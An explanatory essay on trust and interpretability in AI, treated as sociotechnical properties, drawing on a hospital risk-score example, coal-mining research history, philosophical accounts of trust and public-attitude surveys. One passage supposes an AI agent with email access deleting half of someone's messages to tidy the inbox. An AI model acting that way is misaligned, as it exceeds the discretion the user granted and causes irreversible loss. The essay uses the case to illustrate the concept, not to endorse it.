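# Trust and interpretability in AI as sociotechnical properties

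## What does it mean to call trust and interpretability sociotechnical?

Regulators, buyers and users often want AI systems that people can trust and whose outputs they can understand. Engineers tend to look for both qualities in the model. Many researchers in sociology, design and policy study the model together with the people and organisations around it, and call the two qualities sociotechnical.

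A hospital buys software that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of a sudden decline within a day. The score is equally accurate on two wards. On the east ward, nurses check it at the start of every shift, and a doctor comes to the bedside if it is above 70. On the west ward, nurses mute the alert and carry on as before. The east ward's senior nurse helped test the software, and a ward rule requires doctors to respond to a high score within half an hour. The west ward's staff learned about the software by email. Doctors there don't have to respond to a high score, and a consultant once scolded a nurse in front of colleagues for calling about a false alarm.

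Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act as it should. An east-ward nurse who leaves a low-scoring patient alone for an hour is trusting the score. If it is wrong, the patient suffers and the nurse has to answer for it. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it, so the score may well deserve the west ward's trust without getting it. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in AI and found that writers often conflate trust with trustworthiness. They want the two terms kept separate because trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude that only the user can grant.

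Relying on a system means acting on its output, which people can do without trusting the system. If managers ordered the west ward to call a doctor at every score above 70, the nurses would rely on the score but might trust it no more than before. Some philosophers think people can only rely on a machine, and that trust proper is placed in the people behind it. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The case doesn't show that either ward does this, and the east ward may be following the score too readily.

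Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a model gives its outputs, and an explanation is information given to help them understand. Suppose a screen lists the measurements that raised a patient's score, such as a fast pulse and falling blood pressure. A nurse can probably understand this explanation, but the patient, who is the decision subject (the person the output affects), may not. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) defines interpretability as a property of the model but measures it by the conclusions a human user can reach about the model's performance. It then asks, "explainable to whom?"

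A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and working practices through which it has its effects. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk assessment, similarly lists operators, organisational structures, work processes and the external environment alongside hardware and software. On this definition, the hospital has one piece of software but two sociotechnical systems, one in each ward. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report describes a system more narrowly, as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that this covers only the technical part and leaves out the user. By the glossary's definition, the two wards have the same system, and the difference between them is not part of it.

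### From coal faces to software

The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates the idea to 1949, when he worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. The government had just nationalised the mines. Output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absence among the miners who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on how men were working a new seam. Small groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision, and they had few accidents and high output. Elsewhere in the pit, under the mechanised "longwall" method, each man did a single task and supervisors coordinated the work.

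Trist recalled that the lead came from Bamforth, that the mines belonged to the state, and that the coal board's regional managers stopped the research. The managers also objected to any mention of the new seam in the paper that Trist and Bamforth published in 1951, which is why the field's founding text deals with the conventional longwall, the arrangement that was going badly. In most later retellings, including *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), a mine owner instead hires the researchers because workers are unhappy with new machinery.

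Until then, as Trist describes it, engineers designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require and left others to make up for the harm to the workers. He proposed treating people and equipment as two factors, with economic performance and job satisfaction depending on how well the two fitted together. The best evidence came later, from the Durham coalfield, where groups of 40 to 50 men ran a longwall themselves. The Tavistock team compared their coal face with another that had similar conditions, equipment and personnel but the usual organisation. On the self-managed face, output was 25% higher, and accidents, sickness and absence were half as frequent. The machinery can hardly account for the difference. The comparison is close to a real version of the two wards, although it was not a controlled experiment, since the researchers found the self-managing groups already at work,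 and it did not measure trust.

Socio-technical design then spread to computer systems. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, contrasts its progress in the 1960s and 1970s with the much harsher economic climate of the next two decades. By 2000, researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of software for groups, had taken up a related concern. Ackerman (2000), in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, argued that the field's central problem was a "social–technical gap" between what designers know they must support socially and what they can support technically.

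Ackerman's example was P3P, a proposed privacy standard for the web. A website would send the browser a machine-readable statement of its privacy practices, and the browser would compare it with the user's stored preferences, then either agree or raise a warning. For this to work properly, the user would have to set a preference for every possible recipient and every piece of personal information. Sorting recipients into groups does not help much, because people make exceptions. A professor may give a home telephone number to colleagues and withhold it from all students except one gifted undergraduate. People make such decisions every day almost without thinking. Ackerman argued that software handles them badly because it draws coarser distinctions than people do, makes them declare changes of role that they normally make without saying so, and requires a definite answer where they would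 leave things vague.

The risk score has the same problem, because its threshold of 70 applies equally to a patient just out of surgery and to a dying patient who has asked for no more urgent treatment, although a good nurse would know not to call about the dying patient.

Ackerman seriously considered whether better technology, such as machine learning or neural networks, could close the gap. He could not rule it out, but thought it unlikely after at least twenty years of failed attempts. The case for it is much stronger now, since language models can handle context and exceptions that no P3P form could express. But even a perfect model of dying patients would not oblige a doctor on the west ward to come. Better models shrink the part of the gap that comes from software's limited handling of such details, but by themselves they change little about the part that comes from who has the authority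 to do what.

In the meantime, Ackerman recommended "first-order approximations", partial solutions with known trade-offs. For example, a designer can add a chat channel where people sort out exceptions, or build a program that gives advice but leaves the action to the user.

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), however, warns against treating machine-learning researchers' unsupported claims as instances of the gap, because doing so suggests that a little more social input will fix the problem. If the maker had overstated the software's accuracy, consulting more nurses would not make the claim true.

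### Three claims under one word

People who call trust or interpretability sociotechnical may be making any of several claims, and the evidence for one often does nothing for another.

The causal claim is that people, institutions and settings affect how far people trust or understand an AI system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a relevant experiment from 2019. Participants repeatedly played a game in which each side can cooperate or exploit the other. Some played against a person and others against a bot, and the experimenters told them, truly or falsely, which they faced. Bots were better than people at winning cooperation, but lost the advantage once participants knew they were facing a bot. The design usefully separates what the machine does from what people believe it to be. But the experiment is limited as evidence for the causal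 claim because it measured cooperation in a game. It is also better evidence about people than about institutions, since the experimenters varied a belief rather than a workplace rule.

The stronger, definitional claim is that nobody can define trust or interpretability without naming a person, a purpose and a setting. Chen and Metcalf make the same kind of claim about technology in general. They set aside as a truism the idea that technology and society affect each other, and assert that the two are "inextricable". On trust, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* that no single system property or technical measure can capture it. They point out that someone may distrust a hospital but trust one physician who works there. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much trust there is without specifying who is trusted and for what.

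One can accept the causal claim and reject the definitional one. Food prices and night shifts affect what people weigh, but a scale measures weight without reference to either. Similarly, a hospital engineer could define an interpretable model as one with at most ten written rules and still agree that training and staffing decide whether the nurses ever understand it. Duenser and Douglas come close to this position. They call trustworthiness a property of the system, but they also say that the people who design, deploy and use it matter just as much in determining whether it is trustworthy, which lends some support to the definitional claim.

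The definitional claim is more controversial for some terms than for others. It is close to true by definition for trust, which is an attitude that someone holds towards something, but it is open to dispute for trustworthiness and interpretability. Defining interpretability by what "a person" can understand does not settle the dispute, because the definition may not need to specify who that person is. Similarly, "visible" means visible to someone, but ordinary eyesight in daylight is a good enough standard, so nobody has to name the observer.

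Calling trust and interpretability sociotechnical implies that work to improve them should change organisations and rules as well as models. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, treats transparency as a job for the whole sociotechnical system, including colleagues who can explain how the AI behaves. He also wants to protect informal conversation at work because it spreads trust, as when one person trusts the AI because a trusted colleague does. The east ward's senior nurse would be such a colleague.

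The practical claim depends on the causal claim but not on the definitional one. The engineer who counts rules may still think training nurses is the best use of next year's budget. The causal claim alone does not establish the practical one, because a real influence can be too expensive to change.

### Is the word too vague to test?

One objection, also made by people within the field, is that "sociotechnical" is now used so broadly that no evidence could count against applying it. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, searched three databases, found 1,525 articles and, on a preliminary reading, judged the terminology "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Some authors try to use the idea constructively, and others use it to question who holds power over AI. Many use it mainly to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, for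 instance by adding a checklist of social considerations at the end. Chen and Metcalf add that some technologists arguably use the word to push hard social questions outside the engineer's job, the opposite of its original purpose.

Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher* assumes that "there is no such thing as a purely technical system". If that is so, calling a system sociotechnical does not distinguish it from any other. In 1959 Fred Emery, who worked with Trist, proposed a narrower use of the term, limiting it to organisations that depend directly on material equipment for their output and excluding those mainly concerned with values, norms or the interests of groups.

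Chen and Metcalf answer that the sociotechnical perspective is an empirical method for observing how technologies operate in context. That seems fair, but a method can only be more or less useful. The three claims can be true or false, and one can say what would count against each.

Researchers can test the causal claim by keeping the software fixed and changing one feature of the ward, ideally choosing the wards at random. If the west ward gets the half-hour rule and its nurses use and understand the score exactly as before, the rule does not matter. If a series of similar trials on training, supervision and staffing also found no effect, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

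Researchers also need to exclude a more ordinary explanation, which is that software can be equally accurate in two settings but much less useful in one of them. Suppose the software catches 80% of patients who go on to decline and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. On a ward where 20% of patients decline, it raises 240 alarms per 1,000 patients, and 160 of them are right. On a ward where 2% decline, it raises about 114 alarms per 1,000 patients, and only 16 are right. Overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 88% and 90%, but six in seven alarms on the second ward are false, so muting them seems reasonable. Patient mix is part of the setting, but counting it as "social" after the fact, along with anything else that turns out to differ, makes the claim untestable. Researchers need to say beforehand which features they mean.

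An experiment can't directly refute a definition, but it could show that part of one is unnecessary. If a measure computed from the model alone ranked models by how well people understand them, and the ranking held for nurses, auditors and patients, whatever they wanted to know and wherever they worked, the definition of interpretability would not need to mention the person or the setting. If instead nurses understood one model better and engineers looking for a fault understood another better, that would support including the person and the setting in the definition.

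The practical claim would be wrong if spending the same money on the model alone did as much for appropriate reliance. It would also be weaker if organisational changes worked but did not last, and the early record is discouraging. Trist reports that the National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but did nothing with them because it had other priorities. In the East Midlands, the conventional system replaced self-managing groups with high output within a year or two of a new chairman's arrival. A textile mill in Ahmedabad adopted group working in the 1950s. Its automatic weaving sheds kept the practice, but the non-automatic ones gradually went back to the old way as training lapsed and new managers took over.

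## What is someone trusting when they trust an AI system?

A nurse on the east ward who leaves a patient with a low risk score alone for an hour is relying on the software, but also on technicians to have connected it to the right monitors, its maker to have tested it on similar patients, and a doctor to come if the score jumps. People would ordinarily call all of this "trusting the score". If the score then misses a dying patient, it matters whether the nurse had trusted a program, a company or a colleague, because engineers can repair a program but only people and organisations can be held accountable for what happened.

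### Trust and reliance between people

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to rely on their good will, whereas one can merely rely on their habits, fear or greed. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect the profits. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

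Baier analyses trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. Unlike a fixed risk score, an AI agent with access to someone's email also has a good deal of discretion. If it tidies the inbox by deleting half the messages, it has exceeded its discretion as the babysitter did, whether or not it makes sense to speak of its will.

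Management researchers needed a version that they could study in workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. How much trust there is depends partly on the truster, since some people are readier to trust than others, and partly on three qualities that the truster sees in the other party:

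- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A company might trust a good analyst with the figures and not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Trust can require more than ability and honesty. A manager may have both but no particular attachment to an employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. Predictability is not enough either, since employees won't bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes them for it.

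Ability applies easily to software. The risk score's skill can be measured, and it may perform well for adults after surgery but not for children. Integrity applies only partly. An auditor can check whether the software follows its maker's published rules, but the maker, not the software, adopted those rules. Benevolence seems to belong entirely to the maker and the hospital. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the truster perceives to "act and react with volition". That appears to exclude a risk score, but people can perceive volition where there is none, so the definition may still apply. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) cites research in which people treated Facebook as a "quasi-person" and judged it on qualities similar to ability, integrity and benevolence.

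### Trust that a contract will hold

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition of trust in AI that starts with vulnerability. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it only if a default would hurt and the officer knows the score could be wrong. Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing by a mistake, isn't trusting the system. A good deal of research doesn't meet this condition. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets used to study the interpretability of language software, and found only two or three with tasks laborious and serious enough for trust to arise. They measured labour crudely, by the length of the text, but the condition still excludes any study that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

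People trust a model to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. A contract may be explicit or implicit, and it applies in a given context. Suppose two credit models are each right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants, with equal numbers of each, and an explanation shows the loan officer this pattern. The officer now has good reason to trust the second model with salaried applicants. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means having a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Other contracts concern privacy or discrimination, and evidence that a model meets one contract may not show that it meets another.

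A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if that capability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues' example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. Such trust is unwarranted even when the model happens to be good.

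Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree about kidney disease and still not gain intrinsic trust, because they don't know what good reasoning about kidneys looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of the model's behaviour, such as its record in use, its results on test cases or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation, so someone has to show that the test cases resemble those the model will be used on.

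Even this definition, which focuses on the model, must include a person, a contract and a context. This supports the definitional claim about trust. The support is weaker for trustworthiness, because its definition requires a contract and a context but no truster.

### Does trust follow the system?

Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust by changing how trustworthy the model is and measuring people's trust before and after. Researchers might handicap the model, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

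Suppose nurses rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they are to leave a low-scoring patient for an hour, and the average is 80. Researchers then change the software so that it misses half of the patients who decline instead of a fifth, but keep the screen and the ward rules the same. If the average is 78 after a month, almost none of the trust came from the software's performance, whereas if it is 45, much of the trust did.

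Researchers can't run this experiment by degrading the software on a real ward, because patients might die. A simulation would be safe, but nobody in it is vulnerable, and vulnerability is Jacovi and colleagues' first condition for trust, so there would be no trust to measure. Researchers could instead improve the software on a real ward, or measure trust there before and after a planned update.

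The other difficulty is that news of the change can take time to reach the nurses. If their trust rests on a report by the hospital's safety team, it won't change until the team tests the altered software and publishes the result. A researcher who measured their trust before then would wrongly call it unwarranted. But if the hospital tested the software once and never again, the nurses' trust no longer depends on how well the software works. Whether their trust is warranted therefore depends on the safety team's testing as well as on the model.

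Jacovi and colleagues leave most of this outside their theory. They treat trust in the developer as trust between people, and say that their notion of warrant does not apply to it. They accept an expert's opinion as a source of extrinsic trust, but leave it to others to determine which experts deserve trust. These limits are a reasonable way to keep a definition manageable, but they mean that the theory covers least the situation of someone who never sees the software and can rely only on other people, such as the patient.

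### The nurse, the patient and the regulator

Knowles and colleagues start from the variety of people who might be trusting. With a working group at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies and researchers, they assembled an initial 78 texts on trust in AI and sorted the differences between them into an ontology, a structured set of categories. It asks five questions, each with three possible answers:

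- The truster may be a user, a decision subject or a "controller", which covers developers, buyers, auditors and regulators.
- The object of trust may be the technology, an organisation, or structures such as laws and sanctions.
- The basis may be cognitive, social or affective: understanding, dealings with people, or feeling.
- The objective may be to gain trust, maintain it or restore it.
- The benefit may be epistemic (better decisions), instrumental (wider adoption, for example) or intrinsic, where trust is valuable in itself.

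That makes 243 combinations. The hospital's risk score alone produces at least three quite different ones.

| | Nurse (user) | Patient (decision subject) | Regulator (controller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what? | The score, and the doctors who respond to it | The hospital and its staff | The maker's test results, and the laws against falsifying them |
| On what basis? | Seeing the score turn out right or wrong | How staff behave, and a feeling of being in good hands | Formal criteria for accuracy and safety |
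| With what objective? | Maintaining trust despite errors | Gaining trust from someone who may not know the score exists | Gaining trust before approval, restoring it after a failure |
| To what end? | Deciding whom to check first | Accepting care without fear | Deciding whether hospitals may use the software |

A screen that lists a fast pulse and falling blood pressure helps the nurse but does very little for the other two. The nurse also gets feedback every shift and can adjust. A patient often learns that an AI system was involved only after something has gone wrong, and can't easily refuse it. Knowles and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose trust in an algorithm can also lose trust in the organisation behind it, so a single night of failures on the ward may harm the hospital more than the system's maker.

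Regulators are hard to classify. Knowles and colleagues group them with developers because both shape the AI by applying formal criteria, but they admit that the two can have very different agendas, and their texts only touched on regulation. An inspector who can't repeat the maker's trials is vulnerable to invented data, and that is enough for trust on Mayer's definition, though it sounds a little odd to say that an inspector trusts when the job is to check.

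The ontology is most useful for noticing when someone switches from one kind of trust to another. Knowles and colleagues found three fairly coherent strands in the texts, which aim at better decisions, wider uptake and less harm. A company that wants uptake benefits from any trust, even trust produced by an attractive interface, while a nurse who wants to make good decisions benefits only from warranted trust. A promise to "increase trust in AI" could therefore mean increasing warranted trust or increasing trust of any kind.

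The scheme is limited as evidence about the field. The original collection leaned towards explainability, and the group added texts to fill the gaps it noticed. The group also often had to infer which kind of trust a paper was about, because this wasn't stated. It then applied the scheme to 57 papers from a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency and needed no new categories. This is mildly reassuring, although the same people did the sorting and already had the categories.

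### Can anyone trust an AI system at all?

Two of the three columns contain little software, and some writers would leave the nurse's column empty. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the argument in order to oppose it. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, good will or a sense of moral obligation. AI systems have none of these, so they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues count Hatherley (2020) among the philosophers who argue this way.

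*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses the main accounts of trust to argue that AI can be relied on but not trusted. AI does not meet the affective account because it has no emotions, or the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible. It meets the rational account, on which trusting means calculating that the other party will perform, but Ryan says that this account describes reliance rather than trust. Behind this argument about meaning is a moral worry that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

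Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, adds that nobody should need to trust AI. Bryson sees trust as a relationship between peers. With software, people can instead find out how likely it is to do its task, and hold its makers and operators to account when it does damage. Complexity doesn't excuse them, since societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what, even though their employees' brains are harder to inspect than any program. Bryson is particularly firm that the law should never treat an AI system as a responsible party, because punishment works on beings that suffer when they lose liberty or property, which AI systems don't, and companies would use the system's legal status to avoid responsibility themselves.

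Bryson would have people rely on the makers' fear of liability, much as the customers in Baier's shop rely on the guards after the poisoning. This can work well without anyone's good will, but someone has to be able to read the logs, and a patient can't. The patient has to trust whoever reads them, or trust regulators to make the hospital employ such a person. Bryson seems right about where trust should go, but too hopeful that people can do without it.

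Zanotti and colleagues defend the notion of trustworthy AI by asking what purpose it serves. The European guidelines list seven requirements, and accuracy and resistance to attack fall under just one of them, technical robustness and safety. The rest include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability, so "reliable" is too narrow a word to cover them all. For example, software for detecting skin cancer has matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some of it does significantly worse on dark skin, and it is often unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose a separate notion of trust for AI. As with trust between people, the trusted party must be reliable, reliability isn't enough, and the truster is vulnerable. Beyond reliability, trust in AI requires fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, whereas trust between people requires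 something like good will.

The skin example is weaker than it looks, because software that fails on dark skin is unreliable for those patients, and a buyer could discover this by asking for accuracy by skin tone. Responsibility for a wrong diagnosis is a better example, but that is a matter between the hospital, the doctor and the maker, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the software itself. The remaining defence is that regulators need a word for the whole bundle. That is a fair point about convenience, but Ryan could accept it and still prefer another word.

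The premise that AI systems have no motives has also become less certain. Zanotti and colleagues assumed it for the systems of 2023. It is obviously true of a skin scanner, but less obviously true of agents that pursue a goal through hundreds of steps. Still, pursuing a goal is different from caring about a particular person, and an agent has no money or liberty for a court to take away. Ryan's argument from responsibility has held up better than the one from emotion.

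*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* sides with the sceptics on need, stating in its subtitle that "we don't need morally" trustworthy AI. Moral trust involves judging the other party to be, for instance, a responsible or accountable agent. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise compliance-based approaches such as the European guidelines. They deny that trustworthiness is a property a system has once it meets the standards. In their view, trust is something people do and experience, and "trust in AI" means trust in relationships, through AI, with developers, deployers and lawmakers. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others, and want developers to work with communities over the long term. They add that people who have lived with surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system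 that passes every formal test.

They agree with Ryan that trusting the artefact hides the people responsible, but their remedy is lasting collaboration, whereas Bryson relies on logs and prosecutors. Their account explains well why a certificate may not win a community's trust. It explains less well what is wrong when a community trusts a bad tool because its designers were attentive and likeable. The designers' manner then has the same effect as the polished screen in Jacovi and colleagues' example, and recognising the problem requires some notion of whether the tool deserves the trust.

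### What clinicians have to answer for

A clinician who uses an AI system also puts their own trustworthiness at stake. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield argue in *Holding AI to Account* (2022) that research on trustworthy AI usually focuses on one user and one system, and overlooks the colleagues and organisations to whom that user must justify decisions. They draw on years of watching people diagnose and treat breast cancer.

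Researchers observed a British screening programme in which two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. The first wrote a brief comment on a form, sometimes a single word such as "new", and the second added another. The comments could be that short because each reader knew what the other would count as relevant. The form stayed on file for anyone who later questioned the decision. At treatment meetings, radiologists and pathologists presented their findings aloud to surgeons, nurses and administrators, any of whom could ask for more. Nurses learned from these presentations what a competent reading sounds like, well enough to notice a strange one, although they did not learn to read X-rays themselves.

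Developers then built a prototype to replace the first radiologist. It marked suspicious areas on the image without giving reasons. Radiologists who disagreed with a mark had to work out and explain why they could ignore it. This added to the second reader's work, which a human first reader's note had reduced. One radiologist said that a whole row of markers were "all on innocent things". Another had noticed that the computer often marked specks along the edge of the film. From such experiences the radiologists built up what the researchers call a biography of the system, a rough history of its habits. It was probably incomplete and partly wrong, since they were working from memory and didn't know how the system operated. The prototype showed no improvement in real-world use, and the screening programme never adopted it.

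Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing explanations. The system also raised many false alarms, which might have made it fail anyway. The researchers reply that even a system as accurate as a radiologist would need to come with explanations, because clinicians draw on them to explain their own decisions. This is plausible but perhaps too general. Doctors act on blood tests without explaining the chemistry to anyone, because the laboratory's accreditation is enough. A thoroughly tested AI system could gain the same standing, and clinicians might then need explanations only for surprising results.

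Procter and colleagues concede that the study of the prototype is about twenty years old, but argue that the need to justify decisions outlasts any particular technology. That seems right, although the prototype's unexplained marks are dated now that models can produce reasons in fluent prose. The fieldwork shows in detail how an organisation can influence a clinician's judgement of a machine. It can't show how strong this influence is, because the researchers had no comparison group of radiologists who weren't accountable to anyone.

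They suggest replacing the radiologists' private memories with a shared, searchable record of the system's past outputs, the eventual diagnoses and what clinicians decided at the time. A radiologist facing an odd mark could look up similar cases, and be more suspicious of the output if there were none. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the record would tie trust to how the system performs. Someone at the hospital would have to keep entering the diagnoses, including those that arrive years later.

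## Where does public trust in AI come from?

A radiologist who works with the same software every day learns how it tends to perform, but a patient whose X-rays it analyzes sees none of its other results and may not know the clinic uses it.

Most people do not use most of the AI systems that affect them. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) describes the public as "subject to AI" and argues that the usual models of trust do not fit people who are not users. In Mayer and colleagues' workplace model, a person judges the other party, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Someone applying for a loan has trouble with every step. Judging the bank's credit model takes expertise and feedback that the applicant does not have, and there are dozens of other systems to judge. The applicant cannot decide whether to accept a risk without knowing what it is. Acting on distrust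 would mean finding a bank that does not score its applicants. Knowles and Richards do not expect public distrust to discipline companies, because people who dislike a system but cannot refuse it do its owner little harm.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public cannot trust AI systems one at a time and does not need to. Airline passengers do not inspect the engines, but assume that somebody licenses the pilots and grounds unsafe planes. Knowles and Richards want AI to have the same kind of backing, which would give people institutional trust, meaning confidence that rules, oversight and sanctions will restrain organisations. This differs from trusting any one organisation. A customer may think a bank is greedy and still keep savings there because the state guarantees deposits.

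### What makes rules believable

Knowles and Richards take their account of institutions from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that social structures guide what people do and also exist only because people keep acting on them. Giddens distinguished three dimensions of structure:

- Signification is the shared language of symbols. A white coat tells a patient that the person wearing it is a doctor.
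- Legitimation is the set of norms and values that members of the institution are supposed to follow. Sanctions make these visible, and a norm loses its force if people break it without punishment.
- Domination is power over things and people, such as an inspector's right to demand records and order a product off the market.

A "certified" label on the hospital's risk score reassures a patient only if she knows what it means, the certifying body sometimes refuses or withdraws it, and the body's inspectors can get into the maker's offices. In 2021, Knowles and Richards thought AI was weak in all three respects. Companies and governments had published many ethical principles but said little about how to apply them. Researchers were developing standard documents that could give words like "fair" a checkable meaning, but hardly any outsiders had the skill and authority to examine a system and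 stop it.

People usually meet an institution through its representatives, and judge it by how those people behave. Giddens called this "facework", adapting a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A doctor does facework by telling a patient that the hospital tests the software every month and switched it off last spring when it failed. Knowles and Richards recommend telling the public when a harmful system is found and withdrawn, and explaining how rigorous certification is. They expect trust to suffer when companies drop bad systems quietly, certify themselves or make grand promises about what AI will one day do.

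Knowles and Richards intend AI documentation for auditors. They doubt that the public could use it to make decisions, although other researchers had compared it to the nutrition labels on food. An auditor needs an agreed set of facts, such as standard statistics for fairness, and a body of past decisions about which systems were acceptable, similar to case law. Until regulators have decided real cases, experts could write hypothetical ones. A company's internal ethics board can use the same documents, but its approval isn't enough, because the board answers to the company.

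Knowles and Richards also think that explaining to the public how a model works would erode trust, because it implies that individuals have to check the model themselves. They had no data on this, but it seems plausible for a patient who only wants to know that somebody competent is in charge. It seems less so for someone who has lost a benefit and wants to know what counted against them. Knowles and Richards do want people to be able to challenge systems, but they expect documentation to serve those people better than a simplified account of the model.

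A harder problem is that facework can win trust even when an organisation has done nothing to deserve it. Knowles and Richards believe that trying to earn trust makes an organisation more trustworthy. This works only if a rigorous certificate earns more trust than a decorative one, and by their own account the public can't tell the two apart. Someone else has to tell them apart and make the public aware of the difference.

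### What the surveys find

If Knowles and Richards are right, people's beliefs about rules and organisations should predict their trust in AI better than their knowledge of the technology does. In the largest test so far, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each person about one randomly assigned topic, either AI in general or its use in healthcare, in hiring and promotion, or in generating content.

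Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, with 39% willing in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of four groups of beliefs is associated with trust when the other three are held constant. The coefficients were 0.62 for institutional beliefs, 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for perceived risks. Together the four groups accounted for 79% of the variation in trust.

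Knowles and Richards would predict that order, and the gap between 0.62 and 0.11 is large, but it probably overstates the role of institutions. The institutional measure combines the belief that current rules are adequate with the belief that organisations such as governments, universities and technology companies will use AI in the public interest, so it mixes institutional trust with trust in particular organisations. One of the questions about rules also asked whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI. Someone who is comfortable with AI already trusts it to some extent, so the measure partly includes the trust it is used to predict.

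Most respondents (83%) were also unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered the existing ones adequate. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have approved of rules they were unaware of. They may have been judging their government's general competence, or assuming that a product sold so widely must be regulated. They may also have liked AI already and inferred that someone was overseeing it, in which case their trust in AI shaped their beliefs about the rules.

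Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, with different respondents. By 2024, people in most of them saw AI as less trustworthy and were less willing to rely on it, but the average rating of the rules had not changed, so something else must have driven most of the decline. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had by then used generative AI and seen its errors, which would mean trust was responding to the technology.

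KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, paid for part of the study and sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in finding that governance matters. But the university team ran the research independently, and one result is unfavorable to firms that sell assurance. When asked what would make them more willing to trust a system, 86% of people chose a right to keep their data out of it and 84% chose laws or policies on responsible use. Assurance by an independent third party, the measure closest to what Knowles and Richards recommend, came last of eight, though 74% still chose it.

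Surveys from 2026 show that Americans have little trust in the people who make AI. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from November in which 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group in the survey. In August, a CNBC poll asked over a thousand Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, trusted by 35%, and Alex Karp of Palantir did worst, with 81% answering "don't trust".

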